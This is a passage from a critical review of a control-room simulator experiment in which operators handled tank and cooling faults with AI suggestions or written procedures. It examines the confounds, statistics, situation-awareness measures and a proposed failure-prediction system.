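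The quality of the advice is the easiest of these differences to overlook. The advice on the cooling fault came from a smaller model than the advice on the tank, and was harder to carry out by hand. If suggestions helped less with the cooling fault, the cause could be the alarm flood or poorer advice. The supervisor also made the comparison harder to interpret by telling both groups what was wrong and what to concentrate on, which gave the procedure group some of the help that would otherwise have come only from the AI suggestions.

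### Other ways to vary task load

Researchers can also compare normal operation with unexpected events. Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022) did this in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, following professional operators of Australia's electricity market at seven-screen workstations during both training scenarios and regular work. Unexpected events raised the operators' cognitive load, which the team measured mainly through variation in the time between heartbeats.

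This is more realistic than a student at a simulator, but it also combines several causes. During an unexpected event, the operators had less time, looked back and forth between distant screens and talked to each other much more. They also had to search by hand through hundreds of Word documents for the right procedure. Afzal and colleagues could use these observations to suggest better screen layouts, but the comparison doesn't show how much each demand added.

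Changing the alarm rate is a cleaner way to vary task load. In the formaldehyde simulator, researchers could run the nitrogen failure once with only the tank alarms and once with dozens of nuisance alarms added. The fault, the correct response and the AI's advice would stay the same. The amount of information does seem to matter in practice. Afzal and colleagues cite work by Dadashi and colleagues in which alarm episodes with a lot of information took longer to handle than those with little, although too little information also slowed diagnosis.

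Gao and colleagues (2013) varied the complexity of the procedure instead. According to Amazu and colleagues, the experiment compared low- and high-complexity emergency procedures, both on a screen, and measured the effect on workload. This works well for studying procedures, but it would bias a test of AI suggestions in favor of the suggestions. A more complex procedure mainly burdens the people who have to read it, and participants with a suggestion box can skip most of it. The box would look better as the load increased simply because the procedure had become harder to use.

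Another option is to introduce several faults at once. The cooling scenario already does this on a small scale, with a failed controller and a failed manual control. Simultaneous faults are very hard for both people and AI to diagnose because one fault can hide or imitate the symptoms of another. They are a poor way to vary load alone because they make diagnosis harder as well as adding work.

A secondary task, such as answering calls or logging readings, adds work without affecting the plant. How much it interferes with the main task depends on the kind of work it adds. Afzal and colleagues describe a driving-simulator study by Parkes and Coleman in which spoken route guidance worked better than visual guidance, because driving already relies heavily on vision. For the same reason, extra reading would probably interfere with an operator's work more than extra listening.

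The formaldehyde experiment had an unplanned secondary task of this sort. During each run, observers asked participants questions to test their situation awareness, without pausing the simulator. Amazu and colleagues report that some participants found this intrusive, especially when they were short of time or facing many alarms. Most participants got the first question around the sixth minute, but the suggestion group could get it as early as the second because the AI's advice arrived so soon. The interruptions therefore came at different stages of the two groups' work.

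Finally, researchers can shorten the time available. The tank makes this easy because its pressure falls as the pump enlarges the gas space. If the run began with a fuller tank and half as much gas space, the gas space would grow by the same percentage in half the time. The operator would then have half as long to handle the same fault with the same procedure.

### What a counterbalanced design would separate

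Counterbalancing means giving different participants the same scenarios in different orders. It helps because practice can hide differences in difficulty. Suppose that, without practice, people would need 5, 6 and 8 minutes to deal with an easy, a medium and a hard event, and that practice saves one minute on the second run and two on the third. If everyone went from easy to hard, the measured times would be 5, 5 and 6 minutes, and the hard event would appear to take one minute longer than the easy one instead of three.

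If each event comes first, second and third equally often, practice shortens the time for each by an average of one minute. The times become 4, 5 and 7 minutes, and the three-minute difference reappears. The orders 1–2–3, 2–3–1 and 3–1–2 are enough for this. Using all six possible orders would be better, because it would also balance which event follows which. With 23 people in each group, about four would get each order.

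This would remove the effect of order from the formaldehyde experiment, but the high-load scenario would still be the only one with a reactor, a supervisor and a fault that the operator cannot put right. To separate those from load, the researchers would need an easy and a hard version of the same fault. The two tank events would do, with nuisance alarms supplying the flood. Nobody should face the same fault twice, because they would remember the answer, so each group could be split across four sequences:

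| Sequence | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pressure control, few alarms | Nitrogen supply, alarm flood |
| B | Nitrogen supply, alarm flood | Pressure control, few alarms |
| C | Pressure control, alarm flood | Nitrogen supply, few alarms |
| D | Nitrogen supply, few alarms | Pressure control, alarm flood |

Each fault and each position in the session now occurs equally often with and without an alarm flood. The AI uses the same tank model throughout, and the operator can always restore the pressure. If the suggestion group's advantage still shrank during floods, the flood would be the most likely reason. The main drawback is sample size, since 23 people per group leaves only five or six on each sequence, and detecting a change in an advantage usually takes more participants than detecting the advantage itself.

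## Did the suggestions improve performance, and did the benefit survive an alarm flood?

People with the suggestion box dealt with both tank faults much faster than people with only the procedure panel, but they did not fail significantly less often. In the alarm flood, almost every measurable advantage disappeared. *Managing the unexpected*, by Amazu and colleagues, has the fullest comparison, covering 21 people from each group on ten to twelve measures per scenario.

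### What the researchers measured

| Measure | Tank scenarios | Cooling fault |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | From the fault to switching the nitrogen valve to manual | From the fault to switching the cooling water to manual |
| Response time | Pressure control: from the fault to the last adjustment of the nitrogen valve. Nitrogen supply: from the fault to the change to the backup | Time of the last adjustment before the temperature surges, also called survival time (longer is better) |
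| Recovery time | From the fault until the low-pressure alarm clears | Not measured |
| Accuracy | Squared difference between the operator's setting and the middle of the range in the written procedure | Same, for the reactor's cooling temperature |
| Consequence | Severity of the outcome, from safe to implosion | Whether the reactor overheats |
| Error | Shutdown, or pressure still not recovering at the end | Reactor reaches its highest temperature alarm |

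A short reaction time shows that the operator acted early, but the action may not have been the right one. For example, switching the nitrogen valve to manual is part of the repair when the pressure control has failed. When the nitrogen supply has failed, the repair is instead to change to the backup. In the cooling scenario, switching to manual achieves nothing because the manual control has failed too.

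Response time has a different weakness in the pressure-control scenario. A participant who sets the valve correctly after one minute and nudges it after five gets a response time of five minutes.

### Coloured alarms and on-screen procedures

Alarm priorities made little difference in the tank scenarios but may have helped in the flood. With the cooling fault, Group 2 kept the reactor under control for longer than Group 1, whose alarms were all white (p = 0.002), and failed less often (p = 0.034). In a Bayesian network that Amazu and colleagues fitted to the results, the probability of success is 0.52 with priorities and 0.22 without.

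Moving the procedures from paper to a screen made less difference. In the pressure-control scenario, the group with on-screen procedures finished adjusting the valve sooner than the group with paper booklets (p = 0.029). In the nitrogen-supply scenario, its recovery times varied less, with fewer very fast recoveries but also fewer slow ones (p = 0.045). In the alarm flood, the only significant difference was that the on-screen group acknowledged fewer alarms (p = 0.005). Amazu and colleagues suggest that the screen reduced the number of alarms in the easiest scenario, but elsewhere they report a higher number with the screen, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.058).

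Each of these comparisons involved 31 tests, so one or two significant results would be expected by chance. The alarm priorities produced seven and the on-screen procedures three, so the evidence that the on-screen procedures improved performance is weak.

### The tank scenarios

Adding the suggestion box had a much larger effect. This table gives average times in seconds, with standard deviations in brackets. The standardised difference is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread within a group, and is positive when the suggestion group did better. By convention, 0.8 is large.

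| | Procedure group | Suggestion group | Standardised difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control: reaction | 276 (46) | 107 (131) | 1.7 | < 0.001 |
| Pressure control: response | 339 (150) | 259 (170) | 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Nitrogen supply: reaction | 267 (80) | 63 (84) | 2.5 | < 0.001 |
| Nitrogen supply: response | 361 (103) | 155 (169) | 1.5 | < 0.001 |
| Cooling fault: reaction | 190 (117) | 117 (56) | 0.8 | 0.153 |
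| Cooling fault: survival | 788 (208) | 680 (226) | −0.5 | 0.060 |

Recovery was also faster with suggestions in both tank scenarios (p < 0.001 in each). The p-values come from *Managing the unexpected* and the averages from a separate analysis of nearly the same people, so they may not match exactly.

In the pressure-control scenario, the spread of the suggestion group's reaction times is larger than their average of 107 seconds. Since nobody can react before the fault, the times must be lopsided, with many people reacting very quickly and a few taking several minutes, so the median was probably well below the average. Some of the slow participants may have preferred the panel and ignored the box.

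### A head start of about three minutes

The suggestion group began acting about three minutes earlier than the procedure group in both tank scenarios, but it was less clearly faster once it had started. In the nitrogen-supply scenario, the suggestion group took an average of 91 seconds to get from the first switch to the backup supply and the procedure group took 95, so nearly all of the suggestion group's advantage came from starting earlier.

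This calculation is rough because participants who never changed to the backup have no response time. But the pressure-control scenario supports the same conclusion. The procedure group kept adjusting the valve for 63 seconds after its first action, and the suggestion group for 152 seconds. The suggestion group may have had more time to fine-tune, or it may have been following a recommendation that kept changing.

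Early warning is the obvious explanation for the head start. The box can identify the fault before any alarm sounds, as Abbas and colleagues point out, whereas people with only the panel look up an alarm after it sounds. The procedure group's reaction times in the pressure-control scenario also cluster tightly around four and a half minutes after the fault, as they would if most people were waiting for the same alarm.

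Reaction time is really the sum of two delays:

reaction time = time until the first warning + time from the warning to the first action

Suppose, for illustration, that the alarm sounds 240 seconds after the fault and the box gives its warning after 20. The procedure group's 276 seconds would then consist of 240 seconds of waiting and 36 of deciding, and the suggestion group's 107 seconds would consist of 20 of waiting and 87 of deciding. The suggestion group would have reacted much sooner after the fault but taken more than twice as long to act once warned.

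The simulator's logs could settle this, since they record both the alarms and the recommendations. A better experiment would add a group with the procedure panel and an ordinary alarm that goes off when the nitrogen flow doesn't match the valve's setting. If that group were as fast as the one with AI suggestions, the AI's diagnosis and exact settings would have added little to the speed.

In the pressure-control scenario, the suggestion group opened fewer procedures (p < 0.001), so the suggestions may have replaced some reading. In the nitrogen-supply scenario, where the suggestion group gained the most time, procedure use did not differ significantly (p = 0.535). The group may still have looked at the written steps there but started earlier.

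### Faster, but not significantly fewer failures

Error rates did not differ significantly between the procedure and suggestion groups in any scenario. The p-value was 1 in both tank scenarios and 0.176 in the cooling scenario.

When the pressure control failed, there was hardly any room for improvement, because the probability of success estimated with the Bayesian network was 0.99 for the procedure group and 0.98 for the suggestion group. When the nitrogen supply failed, the estimates were 0.86 and 0.91, a difference of about one person in groups of 21.

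Outcome severity is better evidence that the speed was useful. In the nitrogen-supply scenario, the suggestion group's outcomes were less serious (p = 0.004). A run counts as a success if the pressure is recovering at the end, even if air got into the methanol tank earlier and could have formed a flammable mixture, so the error rate doesn't reflect the safety benefit of keeping air out. The benefit also doesn't appear in a cruder analysis by Abbas and colleagues, who averaged each person's results over all the scenarios and found nearly the same consequences in both groups.

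Speed and success may not be closely related in this simulator. Amazu and colleagues calculated how much each measure reduces the uncertainty about whether a person will fail. The number of alarms scored 0.26, the scenario 0.20 and the type of support only 0.01. Reaction time, where the suggestion box had its clearest benefit, was not on the list because the algorithm found no cut-off that helped predict failure. The comparison slightly understates the box's value, since most failures happened with the cooling fault, where an early switch to manual is useless.

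### Thirty-four tests

Amazu and colleagues ran 34 tests on the procedure and suggestion groups and counted p-values below 0.05 as significant. Even if the suggestions had no effect, about 34 × 0.05 = 1.7 of those tests would be significant on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95³⁴, or about 83%.

Of the 34 tests, 15 gave significant results, far too many to attribute to chance. A common way to check which results are convincing individually is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here, the corrected threshold is 0.05 / 34, or about 0.0015.

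| Scenario | Tests | Significant after correction | Significant only before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed pressure control | 12 | Reaction time, recovery time, number of alarms, procedures opened | Overall performance (0.004), alarms silenced (0.010), alarms acknowledged (0.026) |
| Failed nitrogen supply | 12 | Reaction time, response time, recovery time, overall performance, accuracy | Consequence (0.004), number of alarms (0.008) |
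| Cooling fault | 10 | None | Alarms acknowledged (0.018) |

Nine results remain significant. Accuracy only narrowly qualifies, with a p-value of 0.001, while the other eight have p-values below 0.0005. The same nine would also be significant at the 0.0019 threshold that Abbas and colleagues used.

Several of the nine findings overlap, because an operator who acts early will usually also recover early and set off fewer alarms. The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when measures overlap like this, so the less serious outcomes in the nitrogen-supply scenario may well be a real effect, even though the p-value of 0.004 misses the threshold.

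A more lenient method, Benjamini–Hochberg, limits the expected share of false positives among the results it accepts. It would keep 14 of the 15, including the one from the alarm flood. But the alarm-flood result passes only because it is grouped with the very strong tank results. When grouped only with the other nine tests on the cooling fault, it fails under both methods. Ten independent tests would produce at least one p-value of 0.018 or lower about 17% of the time by chance.

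### Two measures to distrust

In the tank scenarios, "overall performance" is based only on recovery time. The fastest quarter of participants are rated "optimal", the next quarter "good" and the rest "poor". Half of the participants are therefore rated poor however well they do, and someone who restored the tank safely but a little more slowly than average gets the same rating as someone who failed to restore it. The suggestion group's better ratings are not evidence of any benefit beyond its faster recovery.

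Accuracy has more serious problems. It is a squared error, so a perfect setting should score zero. Amazu and colleagues replaced six missing values with zeros. If a value was missing because the participant never adjusted the control, that person now has a perfect score. They also describe the suggestion group's accuracy as "higher" and treat that as good, so they may have reversed the scale. If they added the zeros after reversing it, the zeros are the worst possible scores instead. Six values are few among 87 participants and three scenarios, but the result passes the corrected threshold so narrowly that it could depend on them.

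Even with complete data, the measure would favour the box because it scores each entry by its squared distance from the midpoint of the procedure's range. If the range is 4 to 7, the midpoint is 5.5. A participant who enters 4 has followed the procedure but gets an error of 2.25, while one who copies 5.6 from the box gets 0.01. Abbas and colleagues note that the midpoint stays the same whatever state the plant is in. A high accuracy score therefore shows that people entered a number near the middle of the range, which may not have been the right value for the plant's state.

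Comparisons within the suggestion group don't settle whether following the recommended settings closely helped. Abbas and colleagues found that people who deviated more from the agents' settings took longer to recover. But the delay could have caused the deviation, since starting late lets the plant drift and may make the recommended settings harder to match. They also compared pairs of participants. The person who followed the settings more closely recovered faster in one pair and more slowly in another.

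### What happened in the flood

In the cooling scenario, the only significant difference was that the suggestion group acknowledged more alarms. It is unclear whether that is good. Amazu and colleagues describe frequent acknowledgement as a sign that operators have failed to pick out the critical alarm, but they treat it as better alarm management when they compare the groups with and without alarm priorities.

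The suggestion group's average survival time was 108 seconds shorter, but the difference was not statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from about four minutes shorter to half a minute longer. The experiment was too small to show that the suggestions did harm, but its results make a large benefit unlikely. The interval shouldn't be taken too literally, because survival time depends on when a participant last adjusted a control.

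In their summary table, Amazu and colleagues mark the suggestion group's survival time in this scenario as significantly lower, though the p-value is 0.06. They also credit the box with faster recovery "across all scenarios", but they did not measure recovery in the cooling scenario.

Their two statistical models disagree about who did better:

| Probability of success, cooling fault | Group 1 | Group 2 | Procedure group | Suggestion group |
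|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Logistic regression | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Amazu and colleagues base one of their main conclusions on the Bayesian network, which favours paper procedures with alarm priorities. They suggest that paper may work better in very complex situations because it is simple and familiar. But the error rates of the paper and screen groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.555), and the logistic regression ranks the two in the opposite order.

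The regression isn't better evidence, though, because it seems to treat the group number as a quantity, with the same coefficient for every step from Group 1 to Group 4. This assumes that each added tool shifts the odds by the same amount and in the same direction, so the steady improvement along the bottom row largely comes from that assumption. Neither model gives a good reason to prefer one form of help over another in an alarm flood.

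### Why did the advantage disappear?

Abbas and colleagues report that the suggestion group's accuracy declined during the alarm overflow, and they attribute this to the difficulty of following the advice. They compared four of the group's operators before and during the overflow, and found that during it the operators took longer to act, opened more procedures and deviated further from the agent's suggested values. The group lost its advantage in accuracy but did not clearly fall behind the procedure group, since Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.629).

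The agent's advice for the reactor rises and falls like a wave, and a person can only follow a wave late. If the recommended temperature swings by *A* degrees either side of its average, with one full cycle every *P* seconds, and the operator enters each value *d* seconds late, then the largest error is

2*A* × sin(π*d* / *P*)

for delays of up to half a cycle. With an invented cycle of 60 seconds, a delay of 5 seconds gives an error of about half of *A*. At 10 seconds the error equals *A*, which is what an operator would get by setting the average temperature and leaving it alone. At 20 seconds it is 1.7 times *A*. Once the delay passes a sixth of a cycle, trying to follow the advice takes the operator further from it than ignoring the swings would.

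Results could be worse in practice, because the agent recalculates from the reactor's current state and late corrections may cause new swings. Abbas and colleagues accept that the agent needs to account for human delay. Training it to change its advice at most once a minute might be enough.

Divided attention would plausibly lengthen the delay, since participants had to read alarms, talk to the supervisor and type in temperatures during the flood. But both groups faced these distractions, so they explain why the suggestion group lost its advantage only if they interfered more with following the box than with following the panel. They may have, because the number in the box changes constantly and goes out of date while the operator looks away, whereas the panel's written range stays valid.

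The simplest explanation is that the operator could not repair the cooling fault. In the tank scenarios, most of the benefit came from acting sooner, which helps when an early repair ends the event. During the cooling fault, the suggestion group switched the cooling water to manual sooner on average (117 seconds against 190, not significant), but this had no effect. According to Mietkiewicz and colleagues, the box recommended this step first and advised calling the supervisor only after that failed. The supervisor then told both groups what was wrong. After that, the box added little except its temperature settings, which were hard to follow.

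If this is right, the alarm flood may have had little to do with the result, and the suggestion group might have kept or even increased its advantage in the same flood if the tank fault had been repairable.

The sample was also small. With 21 people per group, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference only if it is about 0.9 or more. For the error rate, if 36% of the procedure group succeeded, about 77% of the suggestion group would have had to succeed for the same chance of detection. The box could therefore have helped many people without producing a significant result. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the complex task made participants' behaviour vary widely, which would make a difference even harder to detect.

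Small samples can't fully explain why no such advantage was visible in the alarm flood. The groups were just as small in the tank scenarios, where the effects were clear, so an advantage of that size would have been visible in the flood too.

### Predicting failure and offering to take over

Abbas and colleagues conclude that some situations may call for more automation, because a computer can make rapid adjustments that a person can't. They propose a system that monitors for signs that the operator is about to fail and then offers to control the process. It would take over only if the operator agreed.

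To spot the signs, Abbas and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model, which represents a situation as moving between a few states that can't be observed directly. Every second of the run, the model infers the current state from the plant's readings, the alarms and the operator's actions. In the alarm-overflow scenario, one of its three states appeared only when participants went on to fail. They report an accuracy of 95.8%.

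The paper describes no test on participants whose data had not been used to fit the model. The researchers also used search software to choose the model's settings, including the number of states, and identified the failure state by checking which participants had failed. With fewer than 50 participants, both steps make it easier to fit the peculiarities of the sample. The figure shows that a pattern in the logs separates these failures from these successes, but a new operator might not produce the same pattern.

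The model's accuracy also needs a baseline. The Bayesian network estimated that about two thirds of both groups failed in the cooling scenario, so a model that always predicted failure would be right about two thirds of the time. The model also takes the reactor's temperature as an input, so it may partly be detecting a failure already under way. Abbas and colleagues say the warnings came "well in advance", which is encouraging, but it would be more useful to compare their timing with that of the existing high-temperature alarm.

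Amazu and colleagues tested their Bayesian network more thoroughly, by repeatedly training it on some runs and testing it on others. In an average test set of 82 runs, it caught about 18 of 23 failures and wrongly flagged about 3.5 of 59 successes, an overall accuracy of 89.5%. But their method does not appear to keep each person's runs in the same set, so the network could be trained on someone's first two runs and tested on the third. The network also uses totals, such as the number of alarms in the whole run, that are known only once the run ends, so a control room would need a version that works from the first few minutes.

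False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real plant, where failures are much rarer. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 abnormal events would end in failure. At the same detection rates, the network would catch about 8 of the 10 failures and raise about 58 false alarms, so only one warning in eight would be correct. Operators who kept getting unnecessary offers of help would soon learn to decline them.

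Nobody in the experiment handed over control, so the proposal is untested. A takeover would also prevent the operator from rejecting a wrong diagnosis, and the request for permission would come when the operator was least able to consider it.

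## Did operators understand the plant less well when they had suggestions?

They may have, but the evidence is weak. When researchers questioned participants during the runs, the suggestion group scored lower than the procedure group. However, the two groups were asked different questions, which makes the lower scores hard to interpret. On a questionnaire after each run, the groups rated their own awareness about equally.

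### SART, a rating after the run

The questionnaire was the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART. Participants rated ten aspects of the run, each typically from 1 (low) to 7 (high). Adding up the ratings in three sets gives the demand on the operator's attention (*D*), the supply of attention the operator had available (*S*) and the operator's understanding (*U*). The score is then

SA = U − (D − S)

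The part in brackets is the amount by which the event's demands on attention exceeded what the operator could give, so the score falls as that excess grows. Onencan, Enserink and van de Walle used the same formula in *Nzoia WeShareIt Situation Awareness Dataset* for 35 people who answered the questionnaire before and after a game.

Here are the ratings of an invented participant:

| Part | Ratings | Sum |
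|---|---|---|
| Demand | Instability 5, variability 4, complexity 5 | 14 |
| Supply | Alertness 5, concentration 6, division of attention 4, spare capacity 3 | 18 |
| Understanding | Quantity of information 5, quality of information 6, familiarity 3 | 14 |

The score is 14 − (14 − 18) = 18, on a scale that runs from −14 to 46.

Only three of the ten ratings concern understanding, so a gain elsewhere can offset a loss of understanding in the total score. Suppose a second participant has a suggestion box and finds the event simpler but understands it less, so demand and understanding both fall to 10. The score is 10 − (10 − 18), which is 18 again. SART also relies on people judging their own understanding accurately. Someone who confidently accepted a wrong diagnosis could give high ratings throughout.

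### SPAM, questions during the run

The other measure was the Situation Present Assessment Method, or SPAM. Frank Durso and colleagues developed it in the 1990s for air traffic controllers, and it originally relied on response times. The controller gets a question while the traffic keeps moving and the radar screen stays in view. A controller who knows the answer, or knows where to find it, replies quickly, so a quick correct answer indicates good situation awareness.

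In the formaldehyde plant experiment, researchers instead scored participants' spoken answers to three questions in each run. They asked one while the participant was handling the alarm, one during planning and one after the intervention. They scored each answer from 1 (very low awareness) to 5 (high), according to the protocol that Amazu and colleagues published. The three questions correspond to Endsley's perception, understanding and projection, though the researchers report them as monitoring, planning and intervention.

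Abbas and colleagues describe the overall index as the average of the three scores, but the formula in the protocol takes the square root of that average. This doesn't change which of two runs scores higher.

Scoring answers in this way can capture reasoning that response times don't show, but it relies on the scorer's judgement. If a participant predicts that the pressure will rise "because there's more nitrogen", one scorer might give 4 for naming the right cause and another 3 because the answer leaves out the pump. The protocol doesn't include model answers or a check that two scorers would agree.

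In their paper on lessons from the experiment, Amazu and colleagues nevertheless say that SPAM gave them better insight than SART because it measured participants' awareness at critical points in the run.

### Lower SPAM scores, similar SART ratings

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 23 people from the procedure group with 25 from the suggestion group and found no significant difference on any of the ten SART ratings. The p-values from their t-tests, which compare group averages, ranged from 0.19 for instability to 0.99 for division of attention. The three understanding ratings had p-values of 0.72, 0.37 and 0.88. The researchers did not report a test of the total SART score.

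The SPAM scores did differ, and the suggestion group's were lower on all three questions:

| SPAM score | p (t-test) | p (rank-sum test) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 0.00 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Planning | 0.14 | 0.09 | No |
| Intervention | 0.00 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Overall index | 0.00 | 0.00 | Yes |

A printed p-value of 0.00 means it was below 0.005, so the three significant results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests, which sets the threshold at 0.0125. The rank-sum test compares the order of the scores instead of their averages. Its p-values look one-sided, since none of the ten for SART is above 0.5 and many are about half the t-test's value. If so, the 0.09 for planning should be nearer 0.18.

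Mietkiewicz and colleagues call the drop "substantial", but they show the group averages only in a bar chart. The p-values allow a rough estimate of the drop's size. If the test used one average per person, a p-value below 0.005 with groups of this size requires a standardised difference of at least about 0.85, which is large. If the test treated each person's three runs as separate data points, the difference could be little more than half that.

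The measures may disagree because the suggestion group understood less without realising it. This would be worrying in a real control room, because operators who feel well informed have no reason to go back to the procedure. But SART could also have missed a moderate difference, since groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size is about 0.8 or more. The SPAM scores could also have been lower because of how the researchers asked and scored the questions.

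### Did both groups answer the same questions?

They did for only one question out of three. The protocol by Amazu and colleagues gives these versions for the tank scenarios:

| Question | Standard version | Version for the suggestion group |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Which alarm needs checking first, FAL01 or PAL01, and why? | What is the AI system about? |
| 2. Planning | Why is PAL01 active, and what do you intend to do? | What was the suggestion on, and was it clear what to do and why? |
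| 3. Intervention | What will change in the system now, and why? | Same as standard |

The cooling scenario follows the same pattern with different alarm tags. The protocol prints the AI versions of the questions in brackets after the standard ones, so it is unclear whether the researchers asked both versions or only the AI ones.

If the experimenters asked the suggestion group different questions instead of the ones they asked the procedure group, the two groups' monitoring scores are not comparable. Someone in the procedure group might answer, "PAL01, because the tank could implode if the pressure keeps falling," and score 5. Someone in the suggestion group might answer, "It's about the nitrogen valve." That is a fair reply to the question but shows much less knowledge of the plant. The second person may also know about the implosion risk but was not asked about it.

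The AI version also lowers the scores of people who made little use of the box. Some participants preferred the panel, and Amazu and colleagues observed several who did not notice the suggestion immediately. A participant could diagnose the fault from the tank mimic and still score badly on a question about advice they had not read.

The planning question may have favoured the suggestion group, who could answer it by reading the fault and the recommended actions aloud from the box. This might explain why planning was the only score without a significant difference, even though the AI took over diagnosis more completely than any other task.

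The researchers probably changed the wording because the suggestion group could get its first question as early as minute two. In the tank scenarios, PAL01 had probably not sounded by then, so asking why it was active would have made no sense.

The intervention question is the best remaining evidence of a real loss of awareness, since the wording was the same and the suggestion group still scored significantly lower. However, the groups answered it under different conditions. In their dataset description, Amazu and colleagues say that the suggestion group received its questions immediately after specific actions, while the other groups received theirs mainly at set times. People who had just changed a valve setting had seen less of its effect. Those using the panel may also have just read the procedure's evaluation steps, which could have prompted an answer about what should change.

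### Did the scorers know who had the AI?

The people who scored the answers almost certainly knew which group each participant was in. The protocol assigns recording and scoring to the supervisors and researchers who ran the sessions, and it does not mention hiding the groups from them. They could see whether the participant had a suggestion box. Even someone scoring from a transcript could have identified the group from the first two questions.

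Knowing which group an operator was in can affect how a scorer rates a vague answer. A scorer who expects AI users to be passive may hear "the pressure should go up" as something copied from the box, but accept the same words from the procedure group as a sign of understanding. The bias could also have favored the AI group, because the team had built the box and presumably wanted it to work. In that case the true difference would be larger than the reported one.

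The third question would have been easy to score blind, because both groups were asked it in the same words. Two people who did not know which group each operator was in could have scored transcripts with any mention of the AI removed. If the team kept recordings of the answers, it could still do this.

### Opposite conclusions in one paper

Different parts of the paper by Abbas and colleagues give opposite answers:

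| Part of the paper | Situation awareness with suggestions |
|---|---|
| Abstract | Higher |
| Introduction | Possibly lower |
| Comparison of the groups | Lower |
| Discussion | Lower |
| Conclusion | Higher |

In their conclusion, Abbas and colleagues cite SART and eye tracking as evidence that situation awareness increased. But when they compare the groups, they describe the suggestion group's situation awareness as "effectively lower", and that group had lower values on both the SART and SPAM indexes.

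An error in the SART formula could partly explain the suggestion group's lower understanding score. The formula printed in the paper sets understanding equal to demand minus supply. Taken literally, this ignores the three understanding ratings and makes a high score a bad sign, so the group's lower score would count as an improvement. The formula is more likely a misprint, because a note in the same paper lists the correct ratings for each part and the text refers readers to the protocol. The error may be left over from an earlier draft, since the conclusion also calls the results preliminary.

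The decrease is better supported because it comes from the paper's only direct comparison of the two groups' scores. It also agrees with the result from Mietkiewicz and colleagues, but this adds little support. Both papers used the same SPAM answers, so they have the same problems with questions and scoring.

### Did following the advice improve understanding?

Within the suggestion group, people who followed the advice more closely tended to have higher SPAM scores. Abbas and colleagues found this both for how often participants acknowledged the suggestions and for how close their control settings were to the AI's. They also compared three pairs of participants. In each pair, the person who used the box together with its exact settings had better situation awareness than the other, who relied on the box alone, the panel alone or both.

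This result and the group result can both be true. Suppose the procedure group averages 4.0 on the SPAM index, while in the suggestion group, people who follow the advice closely average 3.4 and the rest average 2.8. Within the suggestion group, following the advice then goes with a higher score, even though both subgroups average less than the procedure group.

The SPAM questions could produce such a correlation by themselves. Two of the suggestion group's three questions were about the advice, and people who had read and followed it would answer them better. The correlation may therefore reflect only familiarity with the advice.

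Prior knowledge is another possible cause. Abbas and colleagues found that participants who were more familiar with control rooms used the suggestions more, and those participants would probably have understood the plant better even without them. Understanding the plant could also lead operators to use the suggestions more, since an operator who understands why the nitrogen flow matters will find it easier to carry out advice about it.

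The statistical evidence for the correlations is also weak. The paper shows those above 0.4, and in a group of 25, a correlation of about 0.4 is just large enough to reach p = 0.05 in a single test. Abbas and colleagues looked at many pairs of measures, so some would reach that level by chance. They do not mention SPAM when they describe the correlations that remained significant after correction. The three pairs of participants add little evidence, because the researchers selected those six people from about 25 by their preferred source of help.

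To find out whether following suggestions improves understanding, researchers would have to vary how much people follow them. They could tell half of the suggestion group to carry out every suggestion and the other half to use the suggestions only for reference, then ask both halves the same questions about the plant.

### What eye tracking can show

The glasses recorded where and for how long participants looked, how their eyes moved, and how wide their pupils were. The suggestion group had longer fixations (periods when the eyes stay on one spot), smaller and slower eye movements between fixations, and narrower pupils than the procedure group.

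This eye-tracking pattern can't establish whether operators' situation awareness rose or fell, because Abbas and colleagues interpret it both ways. When they compare the groups, they describe the pattern as more focused and deliberate processing, perhaps because the task seemed less demanding or engaging. In their summary of that comparison, they treat it as a sign of reduced situation awareness, but in the conclusion they treat it as evidence of increased awareness.

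Gaze is hard to interpret because the same eye movements can accompany different thoughts. One operator might look at the pressure reading for two seconds and work out that the nitrogen has stopped, while another looks for just as long because the number makes no sense. Abbas and colleagues themselves note that long fixations can mean deep processing, interest or confusion. Layout also affects gaze, since reading a few lines in a small box takes smaller eye movements than searching three screens, whatever the reader understands.

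Eye tracking is more informative when it shows what people did not look at. An operator who accepted a diagnosis of low nitrogen flow without ever looking at the flow reading cannot have checked the diagnosis against it. This would be good evidence of a gap in perception, the first of Endsley's three levels, but weaker evidence about the other two, because the operator might still have understood the fault from the text in the box.

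According to the simulator logs, the suggestion group opened fewer mimics, so it may have seen less of the plant. But it also had fewer alarms, and therefore less reason to open mimics.

### Over-reliance or missing information?

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the suggestion group may have had lower SPAM scores because they relied too much on the AI. They think operators who work through the procedures take longer but understand the situation better. This is plausible, because operators see the evidence for the diagnosis as they follow the troubleshooting steps, and they may miss it if they follow the AI's suggestion instead.

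Participants who relied more on the AI's suggestions tended to understand the plant better, which is the opposite of what we would expect if over-reliance were the cause. Similarly, in one pair, the participant who used only the panel had lower awareness than the one who followed the AI. This is only weak evidence against over-reliance, because the questions favoured people who had read the suggestions. There is no direct evidence for over-reliance either, since nobody measured whether participants relied on the suggestions more than their accuracy justified.

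The content of the advice could also explain the result. The box's shortened steps left out which readings supported the diagnosis. They also left out what should happen after the action, which the intervention question tested. Participants might have read this information if the box had included it. If so, the problem was how the advice was edited, not their attitude to the AI.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Over-reliance calls for training, or for a design that makes operators commit to their own diagnosis first. If information was missing, the suggestion box could supply it with one extra line: "Nitrogen flow is low although the valve is in automatic. After the change, pressure should start to rise." An experiment could compare the box with and without this line. If the longer version raised scores on the intervention question without slowing anyone down, missing information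 would be the better explanation.

The apparent conflicts between the panel and the box may also have lowered operators' understanding of the plant. More explanation in the box, or less trust in it, would not necessarily prevent these conflicts.

### Suggestions in a hurry, procedures otherwise

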